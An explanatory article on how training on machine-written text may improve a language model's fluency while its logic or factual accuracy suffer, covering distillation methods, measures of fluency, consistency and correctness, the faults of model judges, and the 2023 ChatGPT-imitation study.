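# Fluency and correctness in language models trained on machine-written text

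## How models learn from text written by models

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment in a text. Developers train it on a large body of text, and for most of the field's history people wrote nearly all of that text. Today other models, or earlier versions of the same model, write much of the text used to train a new one. This text is usually called synthetic data. The question is whether training on it can make a model's reasoning read well while its logic gets worse and its factual claims become less accurate.

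Suppose someone asks how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6, and a model writes this:

> Of these numbers, 25 are divisible by 4 and 16 are divisible by 6. A number divisible by both is divisible by their product, 24. There are four such numbers, and we have counted each of them twice, so the total is 25 + 16 − 4 = 37.

The solution reads like a textbook. The plan (count both groups, subtract the overlap) and the arithmetic are right, but the second sentence is false, because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The overlap is the eight multiples of 12, so the answer is 33. The mistake doesn't reduce the passage's fluency, meaning how well it reads whether or not it is true. A second model trained on thousands of such solutions would practice both the style and the mistake, and it is far from obvious that it would learn both to the same degree.

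### Next-token prediction

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a training text of n tokens, and let p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ be the probability that the model gives, at each position, to the token that actually stands there, given everything before it. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is the average of minus the logarithm of these probabilities:

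L = −(1/n) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

A token in the training text adds nothing to the training loss if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 if the model gave it 0.5, and 4.61 if the model gave it 0.01. People often call this token the "correct" one, but that means only that it appears in the text. If the text has 24 where it should have 12, the "correct" token is 24, and training raises its probability.

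The averaging matters too. Imagine a sound solution of 100 tokens in which a single token, the 12, decides whether the argument holds. A model that gives 0.9 to each of the other 99 tokens and 0.01 to the decisive one has a loss of 0.150. A model that gives 0.85 to every token, the decisive one included, has a loss of 0.163. So the model with the lower loss is the one that would nearly always get the step wrong. (Nearly a third of its loss comes from that one token, so further training on sound solutions would push hard against the error. A low loss is compatible with a bad step; it does not protect one.)

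Developers use this loss in pretraining, on trillions of tokens of general text, and again in supervised fine-tuning, on a much smaller set of example answers, until the model answers questions the way the examples do. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. For the counting problem, a simple program could give 1 to any solution that ends in 33 and 0 to the rest. The solution above would get 0, and that score would apply to its sound sentences as much as to its false one.

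### How machine-written text enters training

Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The model that supplies the output is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. In *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course on training methods, Nathan Lambert points out that distillation strictly means training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, but that people also use the word whenever a weaker model trains on text from a stronger one.

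**Copying answers and traces.** In the everyday kind of distillation, which is easier to carry out, a developer sends questions to the teacher, collects the answers and runs supervised fine-tuning on them. In *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) used the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to write answers, then trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions on them. They gave the teacher long prompts tailored to each task and gave the students short, plain ones, so that the students would learn to produce the better answers without the long prompts.

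The copied text now often includes a reasoning trace, the written steps that a model produces before its final answer. Among the well-known public training sets Lambert lists, Stanford Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 (2024) had about a million prompts and 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens. The average example grew from about 500 tokens in Tülu 3 to more than 8,000 in OpenThoughts 3, presumably because OpenThoughts 3 was built for reasoning. Lambert judges that synthetic text has "largely won" over human writing as a source of fine-tuning answers, but he finds the picture mixed for preference data, where someone marks the better of two answers.

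**Matching probabilities.** A text shows one token at each position, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show the alternatives. To use them, the developer replaces the loss at each position with

ℓ = −Σ q(a) · log p(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, q(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and p(a) the student's. If q puts everything on a single token, this is the ordinary next-token loss again. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split the formula into two parts: the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. Lowering ℓ therefore means moving towards the teacher, right or wrong. It does carry over more than the text would. Had the teacher in the counting example given 0.5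 to 24 and 0.4 to 12 before it wrote 24, a student that copied the text would learn 24, while a student that matched the probabilities would learn that the choice was nearly a toss-up.

The source of the text on which the two models are compared also matters. If the teacher wrote it, the student gets no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher provides its next-token probabilities at each point. This guidance can still be poor. Song and Zheng cite work on mathematics in which a teacher's continuations became less accurate as the student's part of the text grew longer.

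On-policy distillation reached some of the largest open models in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes training specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A single student then learned to match the full token probabilities of more than ten of these teachers. This step replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's earlier procedure, so scores for good answers still shape the final model, but indirectly, through the teachers. Lambert names Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as another case. He adds that teacher and student normally have to split text into the same tokens, which is part of why the method works well within one developer's family of models.

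**Self-distillation.** A developer who already has the strongest model has no better model to use as a teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model, usually given extra information such as the solution. A model that would have written "their product, 24" may well give those words a low probability once it is shown that the answer is 33. Training then moves the probabilities it gives without the extra information towards those it gives with it. Lambert's example is Composer 2.5, a model from the software company Cursor. A judge checks the model's attempts for common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one, and the model learns to continue without the hint as it would have with it. Song and Zheng's survey covers more than twenty variants of self-distillation, most of them from 2026. The method is therefore common in research, but it is less clear how widely it is used for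 commercial models.

**Retraining on filtered answers.** Rejection sampling is an older procedure that needs no teacher and no probabilities. The model writes many answers to each question, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model trains on those. Lambert's course lists it among the core steps of training, next to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which marks it as standard but gives no measure of how much text it contributes. The quality of the remaining text depends on the filter. A filter that checks only for a final answer of 33 will keep any solution that ends in 33, whatever the reasoning.

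Models take in the most machine-written text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, explain that larger and larger training runs need far more human text than is available. The common remedy is to have a model rewrite existing web pages, for instance as questions and answers, tutorials or encyclopedia entries. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data a "standard component" of training. They cite the Nemotron-CC dataset, which contains two trillion rephrased tokens, and several recent models that each used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

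*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model for which the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. The report does not give the synthetic share of that mix, but it would be about two fifths if all the synthetic text went in once. Small projects also use rephrased text. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model of 2.7 billion parameters, reports 73 billion rephrased tokens and presents the method as standard practice.

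Some machine-written text also enters training data unintentionally, because the web contains so much of it. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data, citing the risk of model collapse, which is the progressive loss of the original data's variety when successive models train on each other's output.

### Style, structure and content

A student that trains on any of this text could learn its style, structure or content. Style is wording, tone, formatting and length. Structure is the order and kind of the reasoning steps, including checking and backtracking. Content is the claims, which can be true or false, and the inferences, which can be valid or invalid. Here is a correct solution to the counting problem, followed by three altered versions of it.

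| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 25 of the numbers are divisible by 4 and 16 by 6. The numbers in both groups are the multiples of 12, and there are 8 of them. 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. |
| Style altered | Let's count! We have 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. Careful, though: the numbers in both groups are the multiples of 12, all 8 of them. So we get 25 + 16 − 8 = **33**. |
| Structure altered | 25 of the numbers are divisible by 4 and 16 by 6. The numbers in both groups are the multiples of 12, and there are 8 of them. 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. Check: among the first twelve numbers, 4, 6, 8 and 12 qualify, and every further block of twelve has four as well. Eight blocks give 32, and 100 makes 33. |
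| Content altered | 25 of the numbers are divisible by 4 and 16 by 6. The numbers in both groups are the multiples of 24, and there are 4 of them. 25 + 16 − 4 = 37. |

The change in content is the easiest to miss on a quick reading, and it is the only change that makes the answer wrong. The change in structure is harder to classify, because the check adds a kind of step that the original lacked but also adds claims that could have been false.

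Real training data mix the three in the same way. Niklaus and colleagues describe rephrasing as a change of presentation that preserves the information. That fits some of their prompts better than others. One asks for a mathematical word problem with a worked solution, which an ordinary web page does not contain. The rewriting in *From Data to Device* shortened the text by about an eighth, probably by dropping repetitive, colloquial and non-educational passages, so some content was lost too. Rewriting can also be unfaithful to the source, so Yu and Xiong train their rewriting models with an explicit reward for faithfulness. Even a careful experiment can change more than one thing at once. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same 1.6 million questions twice, with its reasoning mode on and off, and trained students on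 one kind of answer or the other. They call the difference one of format, but the answers with reasoning are also longer and contain intermediate claims that the short ones leave out.

Much of the dispute over machine-written text is about whether structure counts as style. Suppose a student model trains on a teacher model's traces, starts to check its work, and solves more problems. People who consider checking part of style will conclude that copying a style improved the student's reasoning, while those who consider it substance will conclude that the student learned more than style. They agree about what happened and disagree about what to call it. Whether the copied check helps the student find mistakes is a factual question. A student can learn to write "let me verify this" and then repeat its previous line, or it can learn to redo the calculation.

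### Errors of logic and errors of fact

Content can contain errors of logic, where a step does not follow from what came before, and errors of fact, where a claim about the world is false. "The Thirty Years' War began in 1628 and lasted thirty years, so it ended in 1658" contains an error of fact, because the reasoning is valid but the start date is wrong. If the sentence gave the correct start date, 1618, and still concluded that the war ended in 1658, the error would be one of logic. Checking only the end year would not distinguish the two errors.

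A careful reader can find an error of logic from the text alone, but needs an outside source, such as a history book, to find an error of fact. Some mathematical errors are harder to classify. For example, "a number divisible by both is divisible by their product" is a false general statement that a model might have stored much as it stores a date. It is best classed as an error of logic, because anyone can refute it without looking anything up. Training on machine-written text may not affect both kinds of error equally, since a rule of inference appears in far more documents than an obscure date does.

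Researchers have described the effects of training on model-written text in four ways. One view is that a student model that imitates a teacher's text picks up the teacher's style, while its knowledge and reasoning change little. A second is that repeated training on model text makes a model lose facts, rare ones first, well before its text stops being fluent. A third is that problem-solving ability comes from the form of the reasoning, so a student that learns to lay out, check and revise its steps gets better at solving problems. A fourth is that an ill-fitting answer style keeps a model from using abilities it still has, so its scores fall even though it has lost little or nothing.

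## How fluency, logic and facts are measured separately

The four views predict different changes in a student's fluency, logic and factual accuracy, so testing the views requires measuring all three separately rather than combining them into a single quality score.

### Measures of fluency

The simplest measure of fluency is perplexity. A researcher runs a text through a language model, computes the average loss L from the probabilities this scoring model gives the tokens, and raises e to the power L. A perplexity of 8 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Text with low perplexity is predictable, which mostly makes it read smoothly.

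A fluent sentence can also be false. Suppose a sentence in the counting problem has 20 tokens, and the scoring model gives each one a probability of 0.8 except the decisive number, where it gives 0.5 to the wrong answer, 24, and 0.4 to the right answer, 12. The sentence has a perplexity of 1.28 with the wrong number and 1.29 with the right one, so the false version counts as slightly more fluent. Popular misconceptions should also score well on this measure, because so many people have written them down.

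Developers also ask people which of two answers they prefer. They turn many such choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. A rater who cannot check a claim has to go by how the answer looks. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, warn that reasoning models make this harder, because their answers are more structured and outwardly persuasive, and false content in them looks more credible. (Models trained to imitate ChatGPT misled crowdworkers in much this way.)

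Rating presentation and substance separately helps somewhat. AA-Briefcase, an independent testing company's test of office work, does this with one rating for presentation and another for analytical quality. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), this Google model gained 293 points over its predecessor for presentation and 120 for analytical quality. On the usual Elo scale, it would win 84% of comparisons against its predecessor on presentation and 67% on analysis. The overall rating rose by 126 points, which doesn't show this difference. The analytical rating also comes from comparing pieces of work, so it can miss a false figure that both contain.

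Language models now commonly replace human raters because they are fast and cheap. Shirgaonkar and colleagues had a model grade their student models' chat answers, which had no reference answers, and measured ordinary accuracy on tasks that did. They argue for combining both methods with human grading. Unless the judge checks the claims, a general rating measures how good the answer seems, whether the judge is a model or a person.

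Fluency ratings may also vary little from one text to another. In a pilot study for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated the coherence of physics solutions written by models. They chose the same value in 92.2% of 103 judgements, and the researchers dropped the rating. The main set had 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 107 of them contained a false step.

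### Consistency checks

A consistency check needs no reference answers. The researcher asks a model several logically related questions and tests whether the answers can all be true together.

The easiest relation to test is paraphrase. If two wordings ask the same thing and only one answer is right, two different answers cannot both be right. Artificial Analysis (2026) built a test called AA-Symmetry from 120 questions, each in several forms, with the options reordered, the labels swapped or a yes/no question negated. The test is mainly for decision models, which choose from fixed options and attach a probability to each. A question scores 0 if the model's preferred option changes between forms. Otherwise, as Artificial Analysis defines it, the score is 1 minus the range, across the forms, of

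(p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where p is the probability of the preferred option and K is the number of options. With two options, and p at 0.9 in one form and 0.7 in another, the two values are 0.8 and 0.4, so the question scores 0.6. The formula does not use the right answer at all. A model that is certain of the same wrong option in every form scores a perfect 1.

High consistency is not a sign of careful thought. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with human survey respondents. When a set of questions about values was reworded, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, a model called Scout about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. Few people would conclude that the eight models understood the questions better than the respondents did.

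**Negation.** Suppose a researcher puts 100 statements to a model, each as "A?" and as "not A?", and in 12 of the 100 pairs the model contradicts itself by answering yes to both or no to both. Each statement is either true or false, so exactly one answer in each of those 12 pairs is wrong. That makes at least 12 wrong answers. In the other 88 pairs the two answers stand or fall together. If k of these pairs are wrong, the total number of wrong answers is

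12 + 2k, with k anywhere from 0 to 88.

Between 12 and 188 of the 200 answers are therefore wrong, an error rate of 6% to 94%. The check gives a lower bound on error, and only ground truth, meaning answers established independently of the model, can narrow the range. A model with no contradictions has a lower bound of zero, even if it has every fact backwards.

The two questions also have to be negations of each other. "All swans are white" and "no swans are white" are both false, so a model that rejects both has made no mistake. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* contains pairs of opposing personality statements, which are even further from negations because both can be true of someone who is talkative at work and quiet at home. Scout repeated its answers to identical statements more reliably than people did, yet agreed with more opposing statements, so stable answers aren't necessarily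 compatible with each other.

A transitivity check tests whether a model's answers about an ordering are consistent with each other. For example, a tester might ask whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, whether the Rhine is longer than the Thames, and whether the Danube is longer than the Thames. If the model answers yes, yes and no, at least one answer is wrong, although the check does not show which. A model that answers no to all three passes because its answers are consistent, even though it has ordered the rivers exactly backwards.

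The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. If a model gives 0.7 to A and 0.5 to not-A, the total is 1.2, so at least one is too high. The nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.6 and 0.4, which is more accurate whether or not A is true. If A is true, the squared errors add up to 0.34 for the model's pair and 0.32 for the corrected one. If A is false, they add up to 0.74 and 0.72. The inconsistency therefore adds 0.02 to the error in either case. Most of the error depends on whether A is true, which can't be determined by checking that the probabilities add up to 1.

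A researcher can also use repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same question many times. If seven of ten answers to the counting problem are 37 and three are 33, at least three must be wrong, because at most one value can be right. The correct answer is 33, so seven are wrong. Taking the most common answer often improves accuracy, but here it would select 37.

*MSQA* (2026), a test of short factual questions in many languages, collects up to 32 answers to each question and reports two scores. The first counts a question as solved if any answer is right, and the second only if none is wrong. With eight tries per question, a model that is right 90% of the time on every question would solve nearly all of them by the first score but only 43% by the second. *MSQA* treats the gap as a sign of unstable answers and cautions against reading it as direct evidence about what happens inside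 the model.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) repeats and varies prompts that have known right answers. Its 544 prompts come in families of four, each built around one task that is easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and 100% when success on any of several tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

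Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The prompts were also chosen because models find them hard, so the scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than it did on text. For written reasoning, the more useful part of the result is the method of repeated tries, because a single try can make a model look much more dependable than it is.

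**Trace and answer.** A reasoning trace should lead to the answer that follows it. If the trace arrives at 37 and the final line reads 33, one of the two is wrong. This check catches answers that ignore the reasoning before them. It cannot catch a false step that the model then follows faithfully, as when "their product, 24" leads to 37. (Nor does it establish that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. To study that, researchers have to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.)

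### Comparison with ground truth

With ground truth, a researcher can estimate the error rate itself, provided that the reference answers are right.

The most direct test of factual knowledge is a short question with one answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, whose questions are designed to have a single indisputable answer. They grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which distinguishes models that decline to answer from models that guess. The original set contained wrong reference answers and too many questions on certain topics and in certain formats, which *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) addresses with a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. The equivalent test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only facts that Wikipedia supports, so that they probably appeared in the models' training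 data, and avoids yes/no questions because a model can guess the answers.

Such tests can also separate rare facts from common ones. In *MSQA*, eight models averaged 54.7 on easy and medium questions and 38.9 on hard ones, which are about less visible history, institutions, language and folklore. The most common error was naming the wrong cultural symbol. The wrong symbol was often a globally more familiar one from roughly the right region or topic, so it wouldn't seem odd to a reader who didn't know the right answer.

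Accuracy alone does not show how often a model makes things up. On AA-Omniscience, another test of factual recall, Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of questions right in October 2026. Artificial Analysis reported that its hallucination rate was 11%, against 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, and the rest are mostly refusals, so Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 5% of all questions wrong. The overall scores, 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5, appear to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If so, Opus 5.5 would have got about 65% of questions right and about 17% wrong, both higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's figures.

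A model can also miss a question about a fact it has stored. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) reports on work at Google Research and the Technion that tested separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. So a student that scores lower on short questions after training may have lost the facts or may just have more trouble retrieving them, and the score alone doesn't show which.

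A long answer, such as a biography or a medical explanation, contains many claims, some true and some false. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits the text into single claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia and reports the share that the source supports, so a text with 17 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.85. A model can raise this score by writing only a few safe sentences, so some later methods also consider how many facts the answer contains. Others refine the checking. CLATTER, described by Wang and colleagues, splits a text into claims, matches each to a passage in the source, tests whether the passage implies the claim and then combines the results.

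Checking claims one by one finds errors of fact much more reliably than errors of logic. For example, the sentence "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 and ended in 1648, so it was the longest war in European history" contains two correct dates and a conclusion that does not follow from them. A claim checker would mark the conclusion false because the Hundred Years' War was longer, but it would have missed the bad inference if the conclusion had been true.

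For mathematics and science, the standard score is the share of final answers that match an answer key. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam is a set of very hard questions written because models had scored above 90% on older tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the full exam as a legacy test, along with GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index. Much of the research on distillation relies on the older tests.

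Answer keys also contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. They corrected the key before using it. With the original key, they would have marked some sound solutions wrong and might have accepted a few bad ones.

**Calibration.** A model may attach a confidence to each answer, either as a stated probability or as the share of repeated samples that agree. Expected calibration error measures how far this confidence lies from the truth. The researcher groups answers by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 26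 of them are right. The first group is 0.9 confident and 0.8 accurate, and the second is 0.6 confident and 0.65 accurate, so the expected calibration error is

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A model that tosses a coin on yes/no questions and always reports a confidence of 0.5 has a calibration error of about zero, even though its answers are random. The Brier score partly addresses this problem by averaging the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The coin-tossing model gets 0.25, and a model that is always certain and always right gets 0. For its decision models, Artificial Analysis subtracts the Brier score from accuracy and rescales the result from 0 to 100. A right answer at a confidence of 0.9 gets 99.5 points, a wrong one at 0.5 gets 37.5, and a wrong one at 0.9 gets 9.5. None of these scores measures the reasoning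 behind the answer.

### Step labels and machine-checked proofs

To find errors of logic, someone has to read the steps. For each of 237 physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues recorded whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first false claim. They did not count an omitted proof as an error, or a method that the model tried properly and then gave up. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step that checking only the final answer would have missed.

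Annotators agree less often on step labels than on answers. In the pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one. Counting labels one step apart as agreement raised that to 64%. Step labels are therefore more reliable for counting flawed solutions than for locating the first error.

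Two benchmarks test how well models can do this checking themselves. ProcessBench, from 2024, contains mathematical solutions written by models, in which human experts marked the earliest error. PRMBench, from 2025, contains solutions with specific kinds of errors inserted, such as redundant steps, invalid inferences and missing conditions. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models, most of them small, low-cost versions, on 600 PRMBench items. The models judged 70% to 82% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 58% to 66% of cases. Ling and colleagues also distinguish false steps from missing ones. A checker that judges steps one at a time will not notice that a difficult step was left out if every step shown is true.

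The step error rate turns such labels into a single number:

step error rate = wrong steps / (wrong steps + correct steps)

The error rate leaves out steps that the judge could not decide. If a judge marks 6 of 10 steps correct, 2 wrong and 2 undecided, the rate is 2/8, or 25%. Counting the undecided steps as correct gives 20%, and counting them as wrong gives 40%. This range widens as the judge leaves more steps undecided. The rate may also favor vague writers, because judges are probably most likely to leave vague steps undecided.

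A machine-checked proof needs no judge. The model writes its argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The program would reject any attempted proof that a number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24, because 12 is a counterexample. Models now work this way in research mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

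A proof that passes a formal checker is valid however it reads, so this method separates logic from fluency more cleanly than any other. The checker cannot test whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. If someone writes "divisible by 4 *and* 6" when they meant "or", a sound proof will still answer the wrong question. The method is also of little use in history or medicine, where the doubtful part is usually a premise about the world.

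### Faults of model judges

Few researchers can afford to have experts read thousands of traces, so most step labels in research come from a model, whose biases become part of the measurement. Zheng and colleagues, who helped popularize model judges in 2023, found that judges tended to rate longer answers higher and were influenced by the order of the answers. A preference for confident, polished writing is a particular problem here, because the labels are not supposed to depend on fluency. If training makes a student model's style more confident and its content worse, a judge with this preference may give it a higher score.

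Another problem is that giving judges the answer key may not help them find false steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models judge the same solutions with and without the key. With it, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed) rose from 0.637 to 0.796. The improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the judges flagged 30 percentage points more. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, they flagged 8 points fewer, a change that could easily be due to chance.

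The researchers then told seven of the judges that a wrong answer was correct. When this answer matched a flawed solution's conclusion, the judges flagged the solution 66 points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. When it contradicted a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 points more often. In 83% of these new false alarms, the judge placed the nonexistent error at a specific step within the reasoning. Judges with an answer key largely check the conclusion, even when asked to check the argument.

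Ling and colleagues got a compatible result on PRMBench. Supplying the right answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the one significant difference was negligible in size.

Judges also disagree with each other. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of medical reasoning traces, found a kappa of 0.434 between two judges. Two judges who each flag 30% of steps, for example, would agree on 58% of steps by chance and would need to agree on about 76% to reach that kappa. With this much disagreement, one judge's estimate that 40% of steps are wrong means little on its own. A difference between two models scored by the same judge is more trustworthy, as long as the judge's bias affects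 both models equally.

Jiang and colleagues' audit combined most of the controls now in use. The researchers showed the judge one step at a time, so that a persuasive whole could not hide a weak part, and told it to ignore tone, fluency and confidence. They repeated the test with other judges and with the answer key hidden, and counted undecided steps first as correct and then as wrong. For one judge, the instruction to ignore style roughly halved the measured gap between two models. A judge may not follow that instruction, though, so a stronger control is to rewrite the same claims in another tone and see whether the verdicts change.

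### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | Text that the scoring model finds unlikely | Predictable falsehoods |
| Preference or general quality rating | Text that people or models like less | Errors that the rater does not check |
| Paraphrase and negation | Incompatible answers to equivalent or opposite questions | Errors repeated in every form |
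| Transitivity | Orderings that contradict themselves | A complete ordering that is backwards |
| Sums of probabilities | Confidence that breaks the rules of probability | Coherent confidence in something false |
| Repeated sampling | Unstable answers | Stable wrong answers |
| Trace–answer agreement | An answer that contradicts its own trace | False steps that lead to the stated answer |
| Short factual questions | Wrong or missing recall of single facts | Faulty reasoning, and facts stored but not recalled |
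| Claim-by-claim checking | False or unsupported claims in long texts | Bad inferences with true conclusions, and omissions |
| Final-answer accuracy | Wrong conclusions | False steps behind right answers |
| Expected calibration error | Confidence out of line with accuracy | Ignorance that the model reports accurately |
| Step error rate | Steps that the judge recognizes as false | Missing steps, and errors that the judge shares or leaves undecided |
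| Machine-checked proof | Any invalid step in a formal proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended one, and false premises about the world |

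## The case that imitation copies style and leaves substance behind

In 2023, developers found they could build a chatbot cheaply by fine-tuning a small open model on answers collected from ChatGPT. The makers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people concluded that open models would soon catch up. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested that conclusion on their own imitation models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. Human raters scored these models very highly, but the models did poorly on tests with known answers. The paper, which first appeared in 2023, is the main source of the view that a student model picks up its teacher's style while its knowledge and reasoning change little.

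### The ChatGPT imitation experiment

The researchers fine-tuned three base models, which had only been pretrained, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online. The models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion.

Then 71 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Each worker saw two unlabeled answers and chose the better one or called them equal. Three workers judged each prompt, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the 13B model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers had left out coding and non-English prompts because crowdworkers could not review them reliably.

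But imitation lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions on subjects that Wikipedia covers. The 7B model fell from 17% to 10%, and the 13B model from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Imitation also did not improve scores on tests of general knowledge, coding or school mathematics, even when the researchers added more imitation data.

Meanwhile, the answers came very close to ChatGPT's in style. The last column below compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely any imitator could match ChatGPT's style.

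| Measure of style | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

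One pair of answers shows why the raters' task was difficult, since layout and tone gave no hint of which answer was more accurate. Asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, ChatGPT and the best imitation model both wrote an overview, a numbered list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the researchers judged the imitation "completely inaccurate".

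Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop on Natural Questions to a conflict between conversational training data and the tests, so the drop does not prove that the 7B model forgot two fifths of the facts it could recall before. The model may have become worse at giving a short answer, although the prompt asked for one or two words and included examples. The lack of improvement on four different tests is firmer evidence, and the case that imitation copies style without substance rests mainly on it.

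### Why training favors style

The loss from the first part of this account, the average of −log p over all tokens, suggests a mechanism. Take an answer of 60 tokens. Three of them carry its content, say a name, a year and a place, and the other 57 are the phrasing and layout around them. The student starts by giving every token a probability of 0.3, so its loss is 1.20. Suppose that training raises the 57 to 0.9 and leaves the other three where they were. The loss is then

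L = (57 × 0.105 + 3 × 1.204) / 60 = 0.16

Training has removed 87% of the loss, and the student now writes very much like its teacher. But the chance of getting all three content tokens right is still 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

The example assumes that the content tokens do not improve, but nothing in the formula explains why they wouldn't, since it weights every token equally. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the derivative, which implies that each token pushes on the model with strength 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. At the start, every token's push is 0.7. Once the style tokens reach a probability of 0.9, their push falls to 0.1, while each content token's push is still 0.7, seven times as strong.

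Repetition is a better explanation. A phrase like "Here are the main differences" appears in thousands of ChatGPT's answers, and each appearance makes the student more likely to use it. The year of a particular treaty may appear once, and learning it doesn't help the student answer a question about another treaty. So the 0.3 is best read as the student's probability of giving the right name, year or place in answer to a *new* question. Training can teach the student the answers in the training set without changing that probability.

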